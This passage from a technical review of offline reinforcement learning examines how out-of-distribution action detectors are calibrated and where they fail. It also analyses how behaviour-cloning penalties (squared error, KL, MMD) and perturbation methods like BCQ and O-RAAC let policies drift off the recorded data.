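A search for exactly ten neighbours must break the tie somehow, and will return ten more or less arbitrary actions. About eight will be on the ring, which is more than five units around, so even a recorded ring action will often be far from the closest of them. The median rises to about 0.2 and the threshold to about 0.6. Nearly every action in the middle of the gap now passes. (Fukazawa and colleagues judge this problem from plots of the sampled actions, so the difficulty does not affect their conclusions about it.)

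Real robot states are rarely exactly tied, but a milder form of the same problem arises whenever ten neighbours are too few to cover all the modes.

### How often does it flag the data's own actions?

A multiple of the median does not fix the false-alarm rate, which is how often the detector flags actions that the behaviour policy itself would take. A simple model shows how much this can vary. Suppose the recorded actions in a state are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional region. The number of them within a distance $r$ of a new action from the same policy is roughly Poisson with mean $c r^d$, for some constant $c$, so the chance that there are none is $e^{-c r^d}$. At the median distance $m$, this chance is one half. At $\kappa m$ it is therefore

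$$P(d_t > \kappa m) \approx 2^{-\kappa^d}$$

The same $\kappa$ gives very different false-alarm rates for robots with different numbers of motors. For $\kappa = 3$, the rate is 12.5% with one motor, 0.2% with two, and less than one in a hundred million with Hopper's three. With the six motors of HalfCheetah or Walker2d, it is practically zero.

Real data are less evenly spread, which can raise the rate of flagged actions again. In the ring-and-centre dataset, comparing each action with all the others flags about 4% of the recorded actions, instead of 0.2%, because each mode is sparser towards its edges.

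Differences between states can matter more. Suppose that 60% of the transitions come from a precise controller, with distances of about 0.02, and 40% from an imprecise one, with distances of about 0.1. The median is 0.02 and the threshold 0.06, so the detector flags all of the imprecise controller's actions, 40% of the dataset. If we swap the proportions, the median is 0.1 and the threshold 0.3. A policy can then choose actions 0.25 away from the precise controller's, more than ten times their usual spacing, without being flagged. The false-alarm rate on the data used to compute the median can be as low as 0 and no higher than 50%, because at least half the distances are at or below the median.

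Mao and colleagues account for this kind of unevenness during training. They shrink the allowed radius around recorded actions with a high advantage, meaning a value above the critic's estimate for the state, reasoning that expert actions tend to cluster tightly. A detector could likewise vary its threshold by state.

Work outside reinforcement learning usually sets the false-alarm rate directly. Sun and colleagues choose the threshold so that a high share of in-distribution images, typically 95%, passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same method with a general error level $\alpha$, sorting the reference distances and setting the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed it. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, converts distances to percentiles separately for each starting condition,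 which also deals with the uneven spacing. It uses a "distance to a measure", which averages over several neighbours, so a single stray action has less effect.

Sun and Cheng (2025) report in *LRT-Diffusion* a state-conditional OOD metric alongside return for policies trained on D4RL. They also calibrate a threshold on held-out states to a chosen error level, but it controls how strongly the policy moves towards high-advantage actions, not which actions count as OOD.

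### Consecutive frames

A controller's state and action often change little from one frame to the next. Excluding a transition from its own nearest-neighbour search still leaves the frames just before and after it, which can make the reference distances misleadingly small.

Suppose a smooth controller changes its torque by 0.01 per frame, while the closest torque from any other trajectory is 0.05 away. The median nearest-neighbour distance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.03. If we ran the same controller again, the log would contain no adjacent frames from the new trajectory, so its actions would be 0.05 from the nearest recorded ones and the detector would flag almost all of them. Excluding all actions from the same trajectory when computing each reference distance would fix this.

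On Walker2d's medium data, Gao and colleagues found that the closest state in the whole dataset was nearer, on average, than the closer of the two adjacent frames. This is limited evidence that the problem is minor in practice, because the wider search includes the adjacent frames, so its average could not have been larger. The two frames may also still be among the ten nearest even when neither is the closest. A better reason for optimism is that D4RL's medium data come from a policy that adds fresh randomness to every action, so consecutive torques can differ quite a lot. The problem is probably worse in data from human operators or deterministic controllers.

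### States far from the data

The detector always finds ten neighbours, however far away they are. Suppose the robot in the worked example falls to a lean of 90 degrees. Its three nearest recorded states have leans of 39, 35 and 32 degrees, and torques of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.12. A torque of 0.15 is only 0.01 from one of these torques, so the detector passes it even though the state is OOD.

A flag in such a state is no more informative. If the policy applies a torque of 0.8 to get up, the detector flags the action because it differs from what a leaning robot did. Recording the distance from $s_t$ to its neighbours would at least show when this happens.

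The measured rate also depends on which states are tested. A policy's own test runs may take it to unfamiliar states. This is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who classify a policy's actions on batches of 256 samples during training. Their method measures how far the actions depart from the data in familiar states, but it misses departures that begin only after the robot has drifted somewhere new, so its rates are not interchangeable with rates from test runs.

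### Local Outlier Factor and Mahalanobis distance

To check that their results did not depend on one detector, Fukazawa and colleagues tried two others. Both join the state and action into one vector $x$, after standardising each state dimension and leaving the actions on their scale from −1 to 1.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let $N(x)$ be the 20 points nearest to $x$ and let $r(o)$ be the distance from a point $o$ to its own 20th neighbour. LOF first computes a local density

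$$\rho(x) = \left(\frac{1}{20}\sum_{o \in N(x)} \max\{r(o), \|x - o\|\}\right)^{-1}$$

and then divides the neighbours' average density by the point's own:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{o \in N(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

An LOF near 1 means that $x$ is about as isolated as its neighbours. If the average distance in the first formula is 0.3 for $x$ and 0.1 for each of its neighbours, the LOF is 3, so $x$ is much more isolated than they are. Fukazawa and colleagues set a "contamination" level of 0.01, which places the cut-off so that about 1% of the recorded points count as outliers.

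Because LOF is a ratio, it works better on data that mix precise and clumsy controllers. However, a change in the action can have little effect on the distance between joint state-action vectors. HalfCheetah has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. If the nearest recorded points are 2 units away, mostly because of the state, moving one torque by 0.4 into a gap only increases the distance to $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 2.04$.

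The Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to the recorded points. It then measures how far a point is from the mean, allowing for the spread in each direction:

$$d_{\text{Mah}}^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of this quantity over up to 50,000 recorded points, so about 5% of the dataset exceeds it.

A single Gaussian peaks at its mean, which can fall in the gap between two modes of the data. In the ring-and-centre dataset, the mean is at the origin and the variance in each direction is about 0.33. A typical ring action, at a distance of 0.9, has $d_{\text{Mah}}^2 \approx 2.5$. An action in the middle of the gap scores 0.8, so the detector rates it as more typical than actions on the ring, where 80% of the data are. The threshold is about 2.8, so every action within 0.96 of the origin passes, including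 the entire gap.

Other smooth measures can have the same weakness. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) trains a network to output the distance from the data for any state and action, and uses this distance as a constraint in training. The ideal version of this function is convex, so its value in a gap between two modes can never exceed the larger of its values at those modes. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the policy near the closest recorded state-action pair.

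Results from images support this argument only partly. Sun and colleagues tested their image features for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, their nearest-neighbour detector also accepted 29% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 38% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network. But the Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five test sets, including one of house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the images and the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 28%. A Gaussian can work well when the unfamiliar points are far outside the data, but it is a poor choice for finding gaps within the data.

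The detectors can give very different OOD rates for the same policy. For one policy that perturbs imitated actions on HalfCheetah, Fukazawa and colleagues report rates of 35% by nearest neighbours, 30% by Mahalanobis distance and 3% by LOF.

### What should accompany an OOD rate?

An OOD rate is hard to interpret without the rate on held-out data. To calculate the held-out rate, we can set aside some whole trajectories before building the detector, then test their actions as if a new policy had chosen them. This estimates how often the detector flags the behaviour policy itself. We use whole trajectories because random transitions would still have their adjacent frames in the log.

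Suppose a trained policy has an OOD rate of 1.2%. If the held-out rate is 1%, the policy may be leaving the data no more often than the controllers that produced it. If the held-out rate is 0.01%, most of the flagged actions are probably real departures from the data. Fukazawa and colleagues report nearest-neighbour rates of about 1% for their method on the medium-expert data but don't report a held-out rate, so we cannot tell which case applies. Their comparisons between policies are less affected, since the same threshold applies to every policy.

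A held-out rate is limited because held-out trajectories visit the states that the old controllers visited, while a new policy may visit others. It would help to report the OOD rate separately for steps whose states are about as close to the log as held-out states are, and to give the share of steps that are farther away.

A reader would also need to know:

- the number of neighbours, the type of distance, and the scaling of both states and actions
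- which transitions the reference distances leave out
- the threshold in units of action as well as the value of $\kappa$, so that a reader can compare it with the width of any gap
- whether the tested states come from the dataset or from the policy's own runs, and whether the average is over steps or over runs
- how the rate changes with $\kappa$ and $k$

The last of these takes little extra work, because the same saved runs can be reused for every setting. If one policy has a lower rate than another at every reasonable threshold, the exact choice of $\kappa$ hardly matters for comparing them.

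## Why can a policy trained to imitate the data still leave it?

BC regularisation trains a policy to choose actions that resemble the recorded ones and that the critic rates highly. The policy can still leave the data if the measure of resemblance favours an action that nobody recorded, or if the critic overrates an unsupported action by more than the penalty for differing from the recorded actions. How easily either happens depends on how the method measures resemblance.

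To compare the measures, suppose that half the recorded actions in some state follow a Gaussian centred at −1 and half follow one centred at 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. We ignore torque limits and count an action as supported if it is within 0.3 of either centre. The supported region holds 99.7% of the recorded actions, and the gap between −0.7 and 0.7 holds about 0.1%.

### Squared error

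Fujimoto and Gu, in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proposed the simplest form of BC regularisation. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. They changed only the policy update, adding a penalty for the squared distance between the policy's action $\mu(s)$ and the recorded one:

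$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\mu(s)) - w\,\|\mu(s)-a\|^2\big]$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the penalty. If the recorded actions in a state have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-a)^2\big] = (\mu-m)^2 + v$$

The average squared distance to the recorded actions is smallest at their mean, which in our example is 0, in the middle of the gap. It is 1.01 there and 2.01 at the centre of either mode, so an action that nobody recorded has about half the error of one that copies a mode.

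Wang, Jin and Montana (2024), in *Learning on One Mode*, use a simulated robot arm with four goals, one in each quadrant. Their expert data contain movements towards all four, with actions clustered around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average of these is (0, 0), which points towards none of the goals. A single-Gaussian policy trained by plain behaviour cloning learned this kind of average and scored 14.3, compared with 47.2 for the best method they tested.

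Adding the critic does not necessarily move the policy onto a mode. Suppose the critic's value rises steadily with the action, with slope $g$. The best action is then

$$\mu = m + \frac{g}{2w}$$

In our example, a slope of $2w$ puts the policy on the mode at 1. Half that slope leaves it at 0.5, still in the gap, and twice that slope takes it to 2, far beyond the data.

The variance of the data does not appear in this formula, so the same slope moves the policy equally far whether the recorded actions are tightly clustered or widely spread. If the recorded actions are torques from a precise controller, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a shift of 0.1 is five standard deviations. A squared-error penalty can therefore let a policy leave the data even when the recorded actions have only one mode.

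*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that TD3+BC also divides the critic's values by their average size in each training batch. This makes $w$ less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but a large enough overestimate can still outweigh the penalty. After the division, the walking robot's values of 50 for recorded torques and 80 for the unrecorded torque of 0.9 become 1 and 1.6. If the recorded torques average 0, moving to 0.9 adds $0.81w$ to the penalty, so the false gain of 0.6 exceeds the added penalty whenever $w$ is below about 0.74.

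### Likelihood and forward KL

A policy that outputs a probability distribution can instead maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions, which amounts to minimising forward KL. If the policy can represent two modes, it can match our example exactly. But a single Gaussian is a common choice, and the one that maximises the likelihood has the same mean and standard deviation as the data, 0 and about 1.005. It puts about 51% of its probability in the gap and another 20% below −1.3 or above 1.3, so its leakage is about 71%.

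*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why forward KL allows a policy to leave the data. A region where $\beta$ is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the divergence, however much probability the policy puts there, whereas missing one of $\beta$'s modes increases it greatly. Cai and colleagues also point out that CDC, an earlier method described as using reverse KL, actually uses forward KL.

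Some methods, such as advantage-weighted imitation, multiply each recorded action's log-likelihood by a weight that grows with the action's advantage. The fitted policy can still place much of its probability in the gap. If the weights favour the mode at 1 by nine to one, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.61, and 43% of its probability is in the gap. At 99 to one, about 10% is still there.

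The same pattern appears in the robot-arm experiment, where AWAC, an advantage-weighted method with a Gaussian policy, scored 32.4. Wang, Jin and Montana found that it learned the most rewarding direction but still tended to generate OOD actions.

### How much leakage can forward KL allow?

Fukazawa and colleagues prove that a small forward KL limits leakage. Let $I$ be the support of $\beta$ in a state and let $\delta$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ puts outside it. Let $\pi_I$ be the policy restricted to $I$ and rescaled to have a total probability of 1. Inside the support, $\pi = (1-\delta)\,\pi_I$, and since $\beta$ has all its probability there,

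$$D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi) = D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi_I) - \ln(1-\delta) \ \ge\ -\ln(1-\delta)$$

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging it gives

$$\delta \le 1 - \exp\{-D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)\}$$

The two sides are equal when $\pi_I = \beta$, so a policy reaches the bound exactly if its actions inside the support follow the data distribution and it puts its remaining probability outside the support.

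The bound needs the exact support, so it tells us nothing about Gaussian modes, whose density is never zero. We can repair this by choosing a region that holds a share $\rho$ of the recorded actions. Sorting actions into just two groups, inside and outside, cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\delta} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\delta} \ \le\ D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)$$

| Forward KL | Largest leakage, exact support | Largest leakage, region with 99% of the data |
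|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 42% |
| 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 2 | 86% | 87% |

For the Gaussian fitted to our two modes, forward KL is about 1.6, which limits leakage to at most about 80%. The actual leakage was 71%, so the bound is not especially loose here.

The bound also applies to one state at a time. Because $1-e^{-x}$ is concave, average leakage over the states in the log is at most $1-\exp(-\bar D)$, where $\bar D$ is the average KL. But an average KL of 0.1 could come from a KL of 10 in 1% of states and zero in the rest, and nearly all the policy's actions in that 1% could be unsupported. Small leakage can also add up over a run. At 9.5% per step, the chance of at least one OOD action in ten steps is 63%.

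We can't calculate the forward KL from the BC loss alone. The loss equals the KL plus the entropy of the behaviour policy, which measures how spread out the recorded actions are and is usually unknown. In our example, the fitted Gaussian has a loss of 1.42 and the data have an entropy of −0.19, so the KL is 1.6. If the data had instead come from one broad Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.005, the same policy would have had the same loss but a KL of zero.

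Diffusion and flow policies are trained on a surrogate for the likelihood, so Fukazawa and colleagues present the bound as an idealised account of their own method. They also say their theory gives no finite-sample guarantees when the policy and critic are neural networks or when the data cover only part of the problem.

Perhaps the most important limit is that a large KL does not imply leakage. A policy that copies only the mode at 1 has a forward KL of about 99, yet almost none of its actions are unsupported. Even a modest preference for the better mode can raise the KL substantially. If a policy takes actions from the better mode 95% of the time and the worse one 5%, its forward KL is 0.83. It leaks no more than the data do, but a KL of 0.83 would allow leakage of 56%. A penalty loose enough to let the policy abandon bad actions may therefore also let it leave the data.

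### Reverse KL and the learned imitator

BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) is a family of methods that penalise the distance from a learned imitation of $\beta$, and reverse KL is one of the distances it uses. Forward and reverse KL rank our candidate policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Probability in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to both modes | 1.6 | 18 | 51% |
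| Gaussian on the mode at 1 only | 99 | 0.69 | 0.1% |

If we knew $\beta$ exactly, reverse KL would keep the policy away from actions with zero density under $\beta$. It is infinite whenever the policy gives such actions any probability, so no finite gain in value could justify them. In practice, we have to use an imitator $\hat\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so the protection depends on how well $\hat\beta$ matches $\beta$. Cai and colleagues note that many methods estimate $\beta$ with a single Gaussian. In our example, that Gaussian would put 51% of its probability in the gap, and a policy that copied it would have a reverse KL to $\hat\beta$ of zero.

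A second weakness is visible when we write the divergence as two terms:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\beta) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\beta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$, so minimising reverse KL rewards the policy for being random. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes OOD actions more likely. When they trained policies on expert data with the imitation losses alone, BRAC's reverse KL performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in *BRAC+* by holding the policy's entropy fixed.

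### Maximum mean discrepancy

BEAR, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues introduced with their support constraint, uses a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares samples from two distributions without estimating either density. A kernel $K(x,y)$ scores the similarity of two actions, for example $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$ for a Gaussian kernel of width $h$. The squared discrepancy is

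$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\pi,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim\pi}[K(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\,y\sim\beta}[K(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\beta}[K(y,y')]$$

If we slide a policy of fixed shape along the action axis, only the middle term changes. The discrepancy is therefore smallest wherever the policy's actions are most similar, on average, to the recorded ones. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average similarity in our example is:

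| Kernel width $h$ | Policy centred on 0 | Policy centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The mode is better with the narrow kernel, but the gap is better once the width exceeds about 0.9, a little under half the distance between the modes. For very wide kernels, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is approximately the squared difference between the two means divided by $h^2$, so it has the same weakness as squared error.

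Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, simulated a behaviour policy that chose actions uniformly between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2. They then moved a Gaussian policy of fixed spread across the range and measured a kernel-based penalty at each position. A useful penalty would have been lowest at −1.5 and 1.5, but no kernel setting they tried produced this result. With the widest kernels, the penalty was lowest at 0, where the behaviour policy never chose an action.

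A narrow kernel has a different problem. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared a standard Gaussian behaviour policy with narrower Gaussian policies that had the same mean. A support constraint should accept all the narrower policies, since they only take actions that the behaviour policy also takes. MMD came close to accepting them all only with a wide Gaussian kernel. So the kernels that let a policy specialise seem to be the same ones that favour the gap.

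Zhang and colleagues report a similar failure in their example with modes at −2 and 2, where they say MMD is lowest for a policy centred near zero. However, the Laplacian kernel they used, $\exp(-|x-y|/h)$, does not support this result. Well away from a mode, similarity to that mode is a convex function of the policy's position, so total similarity cannot peak in the middle of a wide gap. A wide Gaussian kernel would favour the mean of the data, which is about 0.8 in their example and also lies in the gap.

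BEAR is meant to keep the discrepancy below a set threshold by raising the penalty's weight when a policy exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues, citing the original BRAC paper, say that policies almost never stay below the threshold in practice. They also tested BEAR on the Walker2d medium-expert data and found that its critic greatly overestimated returns.

### When the critic outbids the penalty

A large enough error in the critic can draw even a perfect imitator of both modes off the data. To find how large the error must be, suppose that all supported actions have the same value, that the critic overrates some unsupported action by $G$, and that the policy can take any shape. Let $w$ be the weight of a KL penalty.

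With forward KL, moving a share $\delta$ of the probability to the overrated action gains $\delta G$. The cheapest way to do this is to shrink the rest of the policy evenly, which costs $-w\ln(1-\delta)$. The policy therefore maximises

$$\delta G + w\ln(1-\delta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{w}{G} \quad \text{if } G > w, \qquad \delta = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

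With reverse KL, the best policy multiplies the imitator's density by $\exp(Q/w)$ and rescales the result. Suppose the imitator puts a share $\delta_0$ of its probability off the support, and the critic overrates all of those actions by $G$. Then

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = \frac{\delta_0}{1-\delta_0}\,e^{G/w}$$

An imitator that leaks 0.1% may look harmless, but the exponential can make up for a very small starting share:

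| $G/w$ | Leakage with forward KL | Leakage with reverse KL, if the imitator leaks 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 2% |
| 5 | 80% | 13% |
| 7 | 86% | 52% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |

In the walking-robot example, the critic overrated the torque of 0.9 by 30. With $w = 10$, the policy could choose that torque two-thirds of the time under the forward penalty. Under the reverse penalty, it could do so 2% of the time if the imitator gave such torques a probability of 0.1%.

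Reverse KL is clearly better for moderate errors if the imitator is good. Forward KL allows no leakage below the threshold $G = w$, but above it the penalty does not depend on where the leaked probability goes, so all of it can go to the most overrated action, however far that action is from the data. The squared-error penalty, by contrast, grows with distance.

These formulas overstate how freely a simple policy can move its probability. A Gaussian policy cannot shift two-thirds of its probability to one distant torque and leave the rest in place, because the whole distribution has to move or widen. The formulas are more accurate for more flexible policies.

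A large enough $w$ prevents the problem in principle, but $G$ is unknown, varies from state to state and may grow during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value a critic assigns to its current policy can rise at every iteration even though the policy stays close to $\beta$ in reverse KL. Their theorem assumes that each update raises the critic's average value for the behaviour policy's actions by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ times the largest change at any action, where $\epsilon$ is the KL. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average rise must exceed 22% of the largest change.

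They argue that this typically holds in states with little data, where the critic's slopes are steep, and that values can then grow without limit. The theorem does not establish this claim, which is about how neural networks behave in practice. To prevent this growth, they penalise steep slopes in the critic, which lowers $G$ directly instead of raising $w$.

### Choosing one mode

A policy could avoid averaging between modes by committing to one of them. Cai and colleagues designed TD3+RKL to do this by combining reverse KL with a policy that cannot become more random. Because squared error ignores the spread of the data, they also weaken the penalty in states where the recorded actions vary widely and strengthen it where they are similar. However, they estimate the spread with a single Gaussian, so a state with two tight modes looks like one with broad coverage, and the penalty weakens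 there despite the gap between the modes.

It is doubtful that the final penalty seeks a mode at all. To avoid estimating $\beta$, Cai and colleagues replace reverse KL with

$$(\mu-a)^2 - c\left(\mu - \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two actions drawn at random from the dataset, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is meant to push the policy away from averages. They set $c = 1$, and the squared terms in $\mu$ then cancel. If all three actions come from the same state, the average penalty is $v/2$ wherever the policy goes. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from the whole dataset, which has mean action $M$, what remains is $2\mu(M-m)$ plus a constant. That is a steady pull in one direction, with no minimum at either mode.

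TD3+RKL nonetheless did better than TD3+BC in the reported results. It averaged 66.2 to TD3+BC's 62.9 on 12 standard D4RL datasets, and 62.0 to 49.4 on nine datasets that Cai and colleagues made by adding random-policy data to the standard ones. They also used their loss alone to clone expert data and found that it did about as well as squared error, or better, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula.

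Mixing random data with expert data can greatly lower a policy's score. On Walker2d, TD3+BC scored 105.7 with expert data alone but 3.5 when random data were added, and TD3+RKL fell from 106.9 to 20.7. Mode averaging could explain some of this drop, but the random data also add poor actions and different states. Cai and colleagues measured returns, not how often the policies chose actions outside the data.

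Wang, Jin and Montana choose a mode more explicitly. Their method, LOM (learning on one mode), has three steps:

1. Fit a mixture of several Gaussians to the recorded actions, with the centres, widths and weights depending on the state.
2. Estimate the average value of the actions in each component, and select the component with the highest.
3. Train a single-Gaussian policy on actions drawn from that component, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

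On the robot-arm task, LOM scored 47.2. A policy that reproduced all four modes scored 17.1, barely more than the averaging policy's 14.3. Most of LOM's advantage on this task seems to come from selecting the most rewarding direction, and avoiding the gap contributes little by itself. Wang, Jin and Montana report that LOM scored best on 12 of 15 D4RL locomotion datasets.

How well LOM works depends on the number of components. With too few, one component has to cover several clusters, and the policy imitates OOD actions again. With too many, each component can become so narrow that the policy has almost no actions to choose from. The right number probably differs between states, and Wang, Jin and Montana note that counting the modes in every state would take a lot of computation.

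In *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that conflicting actions from several behaviour policies push the learned policy towards "an ineffective average behavior". They replace the average with a weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest total weighted distance to the recorded actions. Their method gives more weight to recorded actions close to the current policy and ignores those far away.

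A median is less likely than a mean to fall in a gap between modes. If 90% of the actions are around 1 and 10% around −1, the mean is 0.8 but the median is inside the larger mode. The median can still fall in a gap when the data are symmetrical. For the four clusters in the robot-arm task, the unweighted geometric median is the centre, (0, 0), and a policy that starts there is equally far from all four, so the weights would not favour any of them. Chen and colleagues report the best score on five of nine D4RL datasets, including 102.1 on Hopper medium-replay, where TD3+BC scored 60.9.

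Another approach is to train a second model to reproduce the parts of the data that the policy drops. Vuong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a single model trained both to match the data and to maximise value may do neither well. They therefore require only the average of the policy and an auxiliary model to match $\beta$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\pi(a \mid s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{\text{aux}}(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)$$

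Since $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ cannot be negative, $\pi$ is at most $2\beta$ everywhere. In this ideal solution, a region that holds 0.1% of the data can receive at most 0.2% of the policy's probability, however large the critic's error. The same limit applies to good actions, so a mode with 10% of the data can receive at most 20%. Training only approximates this solution, and a strong signal from the critic can still push the policy away from it. Vuong and colleagues found that they also had to reduce the critic's influence on actions that looked unlike the data.

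### Good scores and a performance ceiling

Despite these problems, BC penalties can work well. On the medium-expert datasets, *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists TD3+BC scores of 90.7 on HalfCheetah, 98.0 on Hopper and 110.1 on Walker2d. SAC with no tie to the data scored less than 2 on each. Fukazawa and colleagues call this type of penalty surprisingly strong in practice, citing ReBRAC, a 2023 reworking of TD3+BC by Tarasov and colleagues.

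One likely reason averaging does not ruin these D4RL scores is that few states in the data have two real action modes, because a half-trained controller and an expert soon reach different states. The scores are therefore weak evidence about what a squared-error penalty does in states that do have two.

The penalty can also keep a policy from the best action. *Proximal Action Replacement* proves that if the recorded action is not the best one and the penalty has any weight, the policy that maximises the combined objective is not optimal either. Its test problem has two-dimensional actions, with the best action at (0, 0) and the data centred on (2, 2). With every form of BC penalty tested, the policy settled between the two. For squared error with equal weights on value and imitation, we can calculate that point as (1, 1). If the data are tightly clustered, this action is neither optimal nor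 supported by the data.

The proposed remedy changes the action to be imitated. In the second half of training, the method compares the recorded action with one from a slowly updated copy of the policy. It imitates whichever lies more nearly in the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest. If that is the copy's action, the method multiplies its imitation loss by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|Q(s,\hat a) - V(s)|}{\tau\,\sigma(s)}\right)$$

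where $\hat a$ is the copy's action, $V(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the values of recorded actions in the state, and $\tau$ is a setting.

This raised TD3+BC's average score across nine D4RL locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Without the weighting, the average was 74.3, with the worst losses on the medium-expert data. The replacement rule needs a safeguard because the policy partly imitates itself, and each replacement can take it further from the data.

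The weighting is an indirect safeguard because it penalizes actions with unusual values, whether or not the actions themselves are unusual. An action far from every recorded one keeps its full weight if the critic gives it an average value. A good, well-supported action loses weight if its value is above average. At $\tau = 0.5$, an action whose value is one standard deviation above the mean keeps only about 14% of its full weight. The higher scores show that loosening the tie to recorded actions can improve performance on these tasks, but they do not measure how often the resulting policies leave the data.

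## How does perturbing an imitated action push it off the data?

With a behaviour-cloning penalty, a large enough error in the critic can pull a policy any distance from the data. Other methods set a fixed limit instead. The policy samples an action from a learned imitation of the behaviour policy, called the anchor $b$, and adds a learned adjustment no larger than a perturbation radius $\Phi$. The policy can't reach a distant action, however much the critic overrates it. A small adjustment may still be enough to take the action outside the supported region where that region is narrow or has a hole in it.

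### BCQ, O-RAAC and UDAC

BCQ draws $n$ anchors from its imitator $G$, a variational autoencoder (VAE), adjusts each one with a second network $\xi$, and takes whichever result the critic rates highest:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{b_i + \xi(s,b_i)} Q\big(s,\, b_i + \xi(s,b_i)\big), \qquad b_1,\dots,b_n \sim G(s)$$

Each coordinate of the adjustment lies between $-\Phi$ and $\Phi$, and $n$ is 10. Training the adjustment network means raising the critic's value for adjusted anchors:

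$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\; b\sim G(s)}\big[Q(s,\, b + \xi(s,b))\big]$$

Fujimoto and colleagues added the adjustment so that the policy could sample fewer actions. Ten samples cover very little of a six-dimensional action space, and without the adjustment the policy might need an impractically large number to find a good action near the data.

With $\Phi = 0$ and $n = 1$, BCQ is close to behaviour cloning, a form of imitation. As $\Phi$ grows to the full width of the action range and $n$ to infinity, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, with nothing tying it to the data. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on expert Hopper data, returns clearly dropped and the value estimates became less stable. They concluded that $\Phi$ should be small enough to keep actions close to the anchors, but large enough to allow learning when the data include exploratory actions.

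Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the design to avoid rare disasters. Their algorithm, O-RAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic), uses a single anchor:

$$\pi(s) = b + \lambda\,\xi(s,b), \qquad b \sim G(s)$$

The network's output lies between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, so $\lambda$ sets the maximum adjustment, as $\Phi$ does. The critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The adjustment network learns to raise CVaR at level 0.1, which the algorithm estimates from eight samples of the lowest tenth of that distribution.

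A risk-averse policy would normally avoid randomness, but Armengol Urpí and colleagues wanted some to prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. In O-RAAC, all the randomness comes from drawing the anchor $b$, and the adjustment is deterministic once $b$ is drawn.

They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, except for HalfCheetah's medium data, where they used 0.5. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 across tasks. Below that range the policy mostly imitated the data, and near 1 the critic's errors dominated. Actions range from −1 to 1, so an adjustment of 0.25 in either direction is not small.

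Both parts of the design matter. Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far, and measured CVaR on the medium data:

| Robot | Anchor alone | O-RAAC | No anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 214 | −55 |
| Walker2d | −84 | 751 | 55 |
| Hopper | 727 | 1416 | 71 |

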